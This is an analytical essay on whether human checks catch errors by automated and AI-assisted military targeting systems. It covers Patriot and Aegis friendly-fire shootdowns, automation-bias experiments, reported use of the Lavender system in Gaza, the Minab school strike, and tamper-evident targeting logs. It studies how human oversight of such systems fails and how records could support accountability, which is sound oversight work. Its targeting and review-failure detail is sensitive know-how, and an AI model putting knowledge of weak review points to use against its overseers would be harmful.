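Official sources give different figures for how long the crew had. The British figure is about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds (Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because a minute might have been long enough to radio the neighbouring battery, whereas in ten seconds the crew could have done little more than accept or reject what the screen showed.

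### A second look that did not save the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They kept the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

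There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the flight path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

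*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer who ordered the launchers back to "ready" did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order set off the attack by accident. According to Central Command, somebody decided to attack the wrong object, whereas in Hawley's account nobody made that decision. Better identification would address the error Central Command describes, but not the one Hawley describes.

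Having several people involved did not help. The two batteries and the command centre all relied on Patriot radars and software, and each had heard what the others thought, so their opinions were not independent. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley reports that a later Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not destroying the missile in flight, which Hawley considers a judgement made with hindsight.

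### After the Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, compared the number of threats with the number of friendly aircraft. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during about 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots also attacked friendly aircraft twice by mistake. That is only about one mistaken attack per 20,500 sorties, but it is 18 percent of the Patriots' 11 engagements.

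The board called for more operator control, which would need new software, displays and training. It also wanted better sharing of the air picture and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Hawley recommended that the Army reconsider the operators' role and develop more expert crews. Operational tests before the war had revealed misclassifications, but operators' training had not covered them. The Army revised the software and added a larger command post to each battalion, similar to the combat centre of an Aegis ship. It then tested these changes with one unit. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The unit had completed its training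 events without reaching the required performance.

Hawley gives no error rate for the test, and he had been warning about Patriot's automatic mode since the early 1990s, so he was not a neutral observer. Still, the result is unusually relevant because the participants were soldiers operating a real weapon and their service already knew what had gone wrong. Changing the equipment without bringing the crews up to standard had not solved the problem.

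### Patriot, Aegis and the Gettysburg

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have similar automatic modes, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred people to make the decisions and had several qualified sailors identify a track. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that identification friend or foe (IFF) could fail and told them to get aircraft to look at an unknown contact. But if time was short, they had to assume that a contact without the correct reply was an enemy.

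In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that training and doctrine had in effect passed control to the machine, even though an operator still gave the order. They mention that the crew of the cruiser Vincennes misread correct Aegis data in 1988 and shot down an airliner, and they do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe.

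On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. During an attack by Houthi forces in the Red Sea, the ship's crew mistook two returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

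The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The data link that shares aircraft positions was also degraded, and crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. Investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

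| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | F/A-18F, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
| Human check | Crew queried the track, then fired | Launchers on standby; two batteries and a command centre involved | Crew assessed the track; commanding officer decided |
| Why it failed | Query repeated the computer's test; aircraft's IFF had a fault | Shared error, or an order that triggered automatic fire | Crew unaware of IFF failure; poor awareness of friendly aircraft |

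The Gettysburg case weakens the simple conclusion that the Navy's culture solves automation bias. It does not show that the Army's culture was just as good, because the two services faced different threats and nobody has published comparable rates of correct and mistaken engagements. Both the Gettysburg and the Tornado cases involved missing IFF replies, which a crew can take as a sign of an enemy when the real cause is broken equipment. A display that showed whether the IFF system was working beside each missing reply would give reviewers a reason to hesitate.

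The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and begun 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. The reforms are recent, and spending does not show whether crews now catch more errors.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Accident inquiries cover only cases in which the checks failed, so they provide little evidence of how often operators catch errors. Researchers have therefore used experiments to study this.

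In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated monitor that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the monitor failed to report an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without a monitor responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. Both groups could see the events on their gauges, but students with a monitor looked at the gauges less. In addition to these errors of omission, the students made errors of commission, following wrong instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

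Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She described a simulation in which people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight with different amounts of help from software. When the software's recommendations were wrong, people using the more automated version made less accurate decisions. Participants made the final decision in both versions, so the difference came from how much of the analysis the software had done beforehand.

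In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Scientific Reports, 2024), Holbrook and colleagues asked people to act as drone operators. Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark. They identified it as enemy or civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree, and could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. The robot's answers were random. The first experiment had 135 students and the second had 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

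The experimenters showed participants the effects of drone strikes on civilians to make the task feel serious. But participants could not look at the marked picture again, so those who doubted their memory could check it only against the robot's opinion. A targeting analyst can often ask for another image. The experiment is good evidence that people defer to an untested adviser when they are unsure, but weaker evidence about what they do when they can verify its advice.

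*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a person or to AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore make soldiers more confident in a system without teaching them how it fails. But the study did not measure the effect of training. It compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, and those who knew a lot probably differed in other ways too, such as education.

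It is unclear how far results from students and the public apply to soldiers. Soldiers have training, access to other sources and responsibility for the consequences, but they also face fatigue, pressure from superiors to produce results and sometimes enemy fire. Surveys of officers at American war colleges have asked how far they trust military AI, but stated trust does not show whether an officer would notice an error such as a mislabelled truck.

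Studies of other professions suggest that expertise protects against automation bias only in some cases. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers were right about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent. When it was correct, all groups scored around 80 percent. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a similar finding but also a contrary one by Mosier and colleagues (1998), who found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss events that the automation had not flagged. Forces should therefore not assume that senior operators are immune. The percentages from student experiments should not be used in a military risk estimate, but the direction of the effect has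 appeared often enough, and among enough professionals, to take seriously.

### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that he said the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. People approved the attacks, so Lavender was a decision-support system.

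According to the report, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had correctly identified about 90 percent as affiliated with a militant group. About two weeks into the war, the military gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence independently. One officer described himself as having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

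Twenty seconds is short, but what the officers checked matters at least as much. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Most people wrongly marked in these ways could easily be men. If 98 of every 100 were, checking the target's sex would catch 2 percent of the errors, however long the officer took.

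The 10 percent error rate is the share of marked people whom the military's own staff judged to be wrongly marked. If it applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 would have had no link to a militant group, but the report does not establish how many of them the military attacked. The rate also depends on the score required to mark someone. The sources described pressure for more targets and changes to the threshold, and a lower threshold would normally produce more mistakes. Even when a person is correctly marked, affiliation with a militant group does not settle whether that person may lawfully be attacked.

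The sources also described casualty cut-off values far above those in the American campaign against Islamic State. In the first weeks, they said, officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions the military approved more than 100 for a senior commander. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family home. Sometimes hours passed before the bombing, and nobody checked whether he was still there. The bombing could then kill his family but not him, an error that checking his identity would not have caught.

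The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. It also said it assessed expected civilian harm for each strike and did not carry out any where that harm would be excessive.

Later reporting has supported parts of the account. Within days, the Guardian described a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how his unit had used machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and said that people made the decisions. The talk is hard to reconcile with a denial that the military used AI to identify militants, but it does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023.

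The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, and that the limit had rarely reached 10 in earlier conflicts with Hamas. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack and maintained that they were lawful. This is the best-supported part of the story, and it concerns an ordinary threshold set by commanders. Once the threshold was raised, many strikes no longer required review by senior officers, whatever software had suggested the target.

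In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they don't separate misidentified targets from civilians killed beside correctly identified ones, or from deaths in fighting that didn't involve Lavender.

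The claims of 20-second checks and a 10 percent error rate therefore still rest on the anonymous officers' accounts. These are credible because they are detailed and come from several people, but they do not establish that every unit worked this way. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing review times, rejection rates and the results of its sample.

### Training, second reviewers, interfaces and time

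*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which they followed wrong advice, but not errors of omission. This makes sense because a warning can make someone question the advice on the screen but does not tell them where to look when the screen shows nothing. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, advised training Patriot crews with confusing scenarios and surprises, which goes further by giving them practice at finding faults. Neither source measures how much such practice reduces mistaken attacks.

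The same experiment compared people working alone with pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss events and follow bad instructions. That fits the F/A-18 case, but a second reviewer can help. Taylor and Potts (2008) reviewed studies of breast-cancer screening and found that having two readers examine each mammogram increased the number of cancers detected. When another reader settled disagreements, double reading also reduced the number of healthy women called back. In screening programmes, the two readers often work separately and both look at the image itself, which gives them the independence that the Patriot crews lacked.

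Software that explains its advice may not help people catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested such explanations with 457 hospital clinicians, whose diagnoses were 73 percent accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. The highlighting could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but most clinicians apparently did not use it that way. In a targeting display, highlighting the supposed rocket launcher under a tarpaulin may make a wrong label more convincing.

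Making people think before they accept advice has worked better than explaining the advice to them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people advice from software on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the software's, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but they did not eliminate it, and participants liked them less. A force could easily adopt the first design by hiding the software's label until the analyst has recorded what the object looks like. Busy analysts would probably resist this, and it is unsuitable for a defence that leaves the crew eight seconds to act.

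Slowing down helps when the delay brings new information. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because its flight path was about to change. More time spent looking at the same blurred picture may do little. In August 2021, American personnel in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours, interpreted what they saw as confirmation that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

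Commanders have less influence than designers over how well a human check works, but they can still make it better or worse. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so brittle or opaque software is a problem for designers rather than operators. That is true of much of the Patriot case, but the Army could have loaded the missing IFF codes, trained crews on false alarms or told them about known misclassifications without redesigning the missile.

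### Comparing checked systems with unaided people

A defender of military AI can reply that people make terrible mistakes without it, as the Kabul strike shows. If software misidentifies 10 percent of its targets and unaided analysts misidentify 15 percent, using the software seems to protect civilians even if nobody checks its work properly.

The alternatives to a flawed human check are also flawed, and accident reports tend to omit the errors that automation prevents. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI was better alone. Combinations gained most when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably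 because people overruled good advice as well as bad. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so the software was older than today's, but stronger software makes this outcome more likely.

Error rates alone can still mislead, because software also changes the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided analysts propose 200 targets a month and are wrong about 15 percent of them, while software proposes 1,000 and is wrong about 10 percent. Without review, the analysts' list would contain 30 wrongly identified people and the software's list 100, so the more accurate software would put more than three times as many people in danger by mistake.

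A review changes both the number of wrong attacks and the number of correct ones. If reviewers stop a share d of the wrong proposals and a share b of the correct ones, then N proposals with an error rate e lead to

wrong attacks = N × e × (1 − d)

correct attacks = N × (1 − e) × (1 − b)

If reviewers of the software's 1,000 proposals catch 60 percent of the errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of the lawful targets, 40 wrong attacks and 855 correct ones remain. If they catch only 2 percent of the errors, 98 wrong attacks remain. To match the analysts' total of 30, they would have to catch 70 percent. For Lavender, neither d nor b is public. Without them, the fact that a person approved each target is almost no evidence of how many errors the approval removed.

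A fair comparison would give the same cases, information and time to people alone, to software alone and to people working with software. It would need an independent way to establish the right answer, and would count wrongful attacks, missed lawful targets and total attacks. The participants should be soldiers who do the job, working under a realistic workload. Errors should also be about as rare as in operations, because people overlook rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A trial in which a third of the recommendations are wrong would greatly overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in operations.

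When a check fails, the test should also show why. Boardman and McNeish list six dimensions of human control that would help identify the cause: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, enough time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The Gettysburg's commander could choose whether to fire but did not understand the situation, and a longer countdown would not have fixed that. Nor would it have helped the officer who, on Hawley's account, ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" without predicting what the system would do next.

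Airports already measure something like d by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. An armed force could do the same in exercises by adding known civilian vehicles to the queue of proposed targets and counting how many its reviewers approve. It should keep these tests well away from live weapons, because a reviewer who approved one of the vehicles would otherwise authorise a real attack.

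## Logging the targeting process

A targeting log records the data, recommendations, advice, approvals and actions behind an attack. A force needs one to find out how well reviewers work in real operations, because planting civilian vehicles in an exercise only measures how well they work during a test. The AutoPractices Project recommends such logs but leaves their contents to each force.

### What a strike file holds and what AI adds

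Armed forces already keep files on planned strikes. For a strike on a truck at the edge of a town, the file would normally contain the intelligence reports and their sources, the grounds for identifying the truck as a rocket launcher, the collateral damage estimate and the legal adviser's opinion. It would also record the officer who approved the strike, the weapon used, the time of each step and the assessed result.

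An investigator could learn from this file that an analyst identified a launcher at 14:02. If the analyst was accepting a suggestion from software, the investigator needs five more entries:

| Added entry | What it would clarify about the truck |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether last night's update made the software more likely to mistake pipes for rockets |
| Input data | Which images the software analysed, and how old or blurred they were |
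| Output and confidence | Whether it rated "launcher" at 95 percent, or at 55 percent with "loaded truck" close behind |
| What the screen showed | Whether the analyst saw the second possibility, or any warning |
| What the operator did, and when | Whether the analyst opened another image or changed the label, and how long that took |

Even recording the software version takes some effort. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes a three-hour test flight in April 2026 in which control of Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed passed between three companies' autonomy programs. After an accident on such a flight, a record of the software version would be of little use unless the log also showed the second at which each program took over. The paper adds that frequent over-the-air updates make it hard to keep auditable records current.

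If software keeps learning during use, the log has to include a saved copy of the model as well as a version number, because the software changes after testers approve it. The AutoPractices Project also wants forces to trace the lineage of their data, meaning where it came from and what happened to it since.

A force that logs the software's explanation of its output should also keep the input and the model, so that engineers can run the case again. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) points out that many explanation methods fit a simpler model to the results of the complicated one, so the explanation only approximates how the software produced its output. An analyst's stated reasons can also be inaccurate if the analyst types them after the strike, when the result is already known.

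### Three grades of record

A unit that had to document a program for sorting photographs as thoroughly as a loitering munition would probably do both badly. The AutoPractices Project asks for stricter records of riskier systems but defines no grades. A force could use three:

| Grade | Typical use | What the log keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Software sorts images or reports and proposes no targets | The usual file, the software version and any output that staff relied on | Two years |
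| Full | Software recommends military equipment away from civilians, or an autonomous weapon operates where staff expect none | All five added entries, and the orders that limited the weapon | Ten years |
| Strict | Any attack on people or near civilians; any weapon that learns during use | Also the raw sensor data, rejected alternatives, the approver's written reasons and any dissent, with a copy outside the unit | As long as a prosecution is possible, which for war crimes can mean indefinitely |

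When a risk grade assigned before an attack determines how much data is kept, the most serious mistakes may be recorded in the least detail. Analysts who have mistaken a school for a barracks, for example, may well rate the attack as low-risk. The grade should therefore also depend on facts that hold even if the identification is wrong, such as the number of people living nearby, the age of the intelligence, or whether somebody dismissed a warning. A force could also save the data required for the highest-risk attacks after every attack, and delete some of it only after a year without any report of civilian harm.

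Limited storage is a weak reason not to keep video of the targeting process. At 5 megabits per second, an hour of video takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so an hour for each of 1,000 targets takes up 2.25 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

### Clocks, chained entries and access

Investigators often need to know which of two events came first. Suppose the operations centre logs an order to abort at 14:03:07, and the drone logs the weapon's release at 14:03:09. The crew appears to have ignored the order and released the weapon two seconds later. But if the drone's clock is three seconds fast, the crew released the weapon at 14:03:06, one second before the order. Investigators can be sure of the sequence only if the gap between the two logged times is larger than the combined possible error of the two clocks.

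Many military systems set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, which the enemy may be jamming. The log should therefore record when each clock last synchronised and how far it may have drifted since. It also needs agreed definitions of the events it records. Such definitions might have prevented the conflicting official figures for the Patriot crew's decision time in 2003.

The next problem is that somebody may change the record afterwards. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, here called a fingerprint. If a single letter of the text changes, so does the fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

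fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 412, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used to compute entry 413's fingerprint. A person with full control of the log could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, or could delete the last entries. The unit should send its latest fingerprint to an outside office at short intervals, such as every hour. The office can then prove any later change to entries made before that fingerprint was sent.

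The chain preserves whatever people enter, whether or not it is accurate. If an analyst writes "no civilians seen" without looking, the chain will preserve that entry too. Staff can still correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one instead of overwriting it.

Operators need to add entries to the log, investigators need to read them, and engineers need the technical data but seldom the names of informants. Nobody whose conduct is recorded in the log, including the supplier, should be able to delete entries. If a company's staff keep the targeting software running at a military headquarters, they have an interest in what an inquiry finds, so the force should keep a copy of the log that they cannot access.

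### What a low rejection rate proves

With a log, a force can count how often operators reject the software's recommendations. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and operators reject only 10 in all. Even if all 10 rejections were of wrong recommendations, the operators approved the other 90. In general,

wrong recommendations approved ≥ wrong recommendations − all rejections

In this example, the operators caught at most 10 percent of the errors. They approved 990 recommendations, of which between 90 and 100 were wrong. The error rate was 10 percent before their review and between 9.1 and 10.1 percent after it, so the review made almost no difference and might have slightly increased the error rate.

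The log records how many recommendations operators rejected but not how many were wrong, so the rejection rate alone does not show how well operators catch errors. A 1 percent rejection rate may reflect perfect work if only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong. A high rate is also ambiguous. If 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, operators who rejected 150 might have caught all of the errors or none of them.

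Independent reviewers have to estimate how many recommendations were wrong, usually by re-examining a random sample. Suppose operators rejected 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers with more time and better evidence find 10 errors in a random sample of 100. This suggests that about 100 of the 1,000 were wrong and that operators approved at least 90 of those. The true error rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. Even at 5 percent, operators approved at least 40 wrong recommendations, which is bad enough to suspend the system while someone finds out why.

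Review times can help explain the result. If most approvals took six seconds and almost nobody opened a second image, the commander can cut the number of proposals or require analysts to open the second image. Such log entries could also replace the disputed testimony about review times in Gaza. Long times are harder to interpret, because an analyst may have stepped away with the target still on the screen.

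### What records revealed in Kabul, Iraq and Syria

The best-known recent investigations concern strikes in which AI had no reported role. The US military said at first that its strike on a white car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had stopped an imminent attack. Reporters from The New York Times obtained security-camera footage from the driver's employer, an aid organisation, that showed him loading containers of water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after they published the footage.

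Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the military's records. He could see a child in the strike zone in the drone's video from about two minutes before launch, though he said a viewer had to be looking for it. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody. Documents that The Times later obtained through a lawsuit showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, long before officials publicly acknowledged them.

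An investigator with more time saw what the crew had missed in the video that misled them. But the evidence that the driver was carrying water came from a camera the military did not own, and a force that investigates only its own log will miss evidence of this kind.

Gaps in the US military's airstrike records have counted against people who reported civilian deaths. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Azmat Khan of The New York Times reviewed more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Staff often dismissed claims because they found no matching strike in their records. In other cases they had no video to check, because the equipment had failed, no aircraft had filmed the strike, or the unit had not kept the footage.

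Ordinary details of how times and positions are recorded can prevent a match between a strike and its log entry. Armed forces use universal time, so a bomb that falls in Mosul at 01:00 on 5 March is logged at 22:00 on 4 March, and a search for 5 March will miss it. A log that rounds positions to the nearest minute of latitude can place a strike more than 900 metres from where it happened, far enough to put it in another neighbourhood of a city.

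Khan also visited more than 100 places where civilians had been hurt. Misidentification was a major factor at 17 percent of them, whereas the military's files showed it playing a part in only 4 percent of the cases the military accepted. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the sites were not a random sample. Still, staff who rely on the original file will tend to repeat the original identification. One remedy is to treat a claim as unresolved, instead of rejecting it, whenever the force's record is missing or incomplete.

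### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, but it relies on anonymous officials who disclosed only part of the findings.

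There is good evidence that the building was misidentified. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the neighbouring naval base by 2016. Later images show three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. According to Just Security, officers there created the coordinates without checking the data against current images.

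At least one analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and written a note about them, but the note went into a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) complained that staff kept revalidating the school as a target regardless. If they did so without looking at new images, each revalidation gave old evidence a recent date. A log should therefore store the date of the evidence separately from the date somebody last approved it.

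AI's role is much less clear. Central Command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Staff entered the site into Maven with its incorrect label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role.

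Other sources describe a smaller role for AI. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, people with knowledge of the strike blame human error. The report explains that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed target already on file. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes whether a model proposed the school, raised its priority or merely displayed it.

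Sources also told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. As The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays it, the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and asked users to verify the information again. A CNN report carried by KEYT places the warnings in critical databases and gives haste as the reason for ignoring them. This is hard to square with the claim that staff wrongly trusted software to warn them. Both can be true if the warnings appeared in one system while other people worked in another, or if commanders switched them off for everyone. An adequate log would settle the matter:

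| Open question | Entry that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a model propose or rank the school, or did staff take it from an old list? | Software version, input and output for that target |
| Did the people reviewing the target see a warning? | What each person's screen showed |
| Who bypassed the warnings, and for how many targets at once? | Named actions with their times |
| Did the approving officer know how old the evidence was? | The target file as that officer received it |

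These details also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. But Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that an attack is a war crime only if it is wilfully directed against civilians or civilian objects, or is indiscriminate. An officer who read a warning and carried on is in a very different position from one who never saw it. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon's records of who saw what would be the best evidence for or against that conclusion.

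Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many they have caught or how often they raise false alarms. If false alarms are common, hurried staff will be tempted to dismiss warnings in bulk, as commanders reportedly did before Minab.

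### The US instruction on civilian harm

After the Kabul strike and Khan's articles, the US Department of Defense adopted a common policy, DoD Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). It requires commands to consider the risk to civilians when they plan operations and to accept reports of harm from any source, including the public. Commands must assess these reports by a common standard, whether American forces more likely than not caused the harm, and keep their data and findings in a form that the whole department can use. This addresses the problem of staff dismissing claims after searching one unit's files. But the instruction covers military operations in general and does not require the AI entries described above.

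The Pentagon does not appear to have formally revoked it but has removed most of the people who carried it out. Since Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025, headcount across several civilian-harm teams has fallen by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack, partly because of the cuts and partly because the command had decided to leave them out of planning. The officials who described this to the Los Angeles Times said such reviews had been routine in recent years but never mandatory, and that one might not have exposed the error.

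According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting manual has new material on reducing civilian harm and warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. But the officers who use it to plan strikes will find it hard to follow up reports of civilian deaths without the staff who used to collect those reports.

### Secrecy, workload and blame

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. AI is hard to understand even for its users, and governments keep its national security uses secret from legislators, courts and the public. A detailed log may do nothing to reduce that secrecy. Marijan likewise thinks outside audits are unlikely, though she expects armed forces to examine their own systems. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because, as she points out, information about how a system works could help an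 enemy corrupt its data. A captured log would be worse, since it would show what score triggers a recommendation and which sources the analysts trust.

A force can keep its targeting logs secret from the enemy and still open them to oversight. Inspectors general and legislators with security clearances can read a log without publishing it. The force could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but a court that obtained the log years later could use it to check that nobody had altered the log.

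Someone must still be able to compel disclosure. In mid-October 2026, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon intended to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports. For months, officials had described the investigation as all but complete, yet the Pentagon maintained that it was still under way. The 30-day period does not start as long as the Pentagon maintains this. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

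Units also complain that record-keeping takes time they don't have. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. If each record took five minutes to write, 1,000 records would take 83 hours of work. Automatic recording would remove most of this work, because software can save its version number, inputs and outputs. If approvers had to write only their reasons, at 30 seconds per target, the total would fall to about eight hours. That is still a lot of time, but a headquarters that can't spare 30 seconds to write down why it is attacking a target is probably not spending enough time on the decision either.

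In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and the technology's reputation survives. Logs could easily make this worse because they record the most detail at the moment of approval. An inquiry may find that a sergeant approved the attack in four seconds and investigate no further.

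Dropping the log would not protect the sergeant, because an inquiry without records can still blame the last person to touch the controls. It would be better to extend the log to decisions made higher up. Alongside the four-second approval, it should record how many proposals were waiting, who set that pace, which faults the testers had already reported, and who decided to field the software anyway. These entries need to be compulsory because officers and contractors will be less willing to record them than the operator's. In the Minab case, a log covering only the launch crew would have been nearly useless, because the reported mistakes were made by analysts, planners and commanders, in some cases years before the launch.

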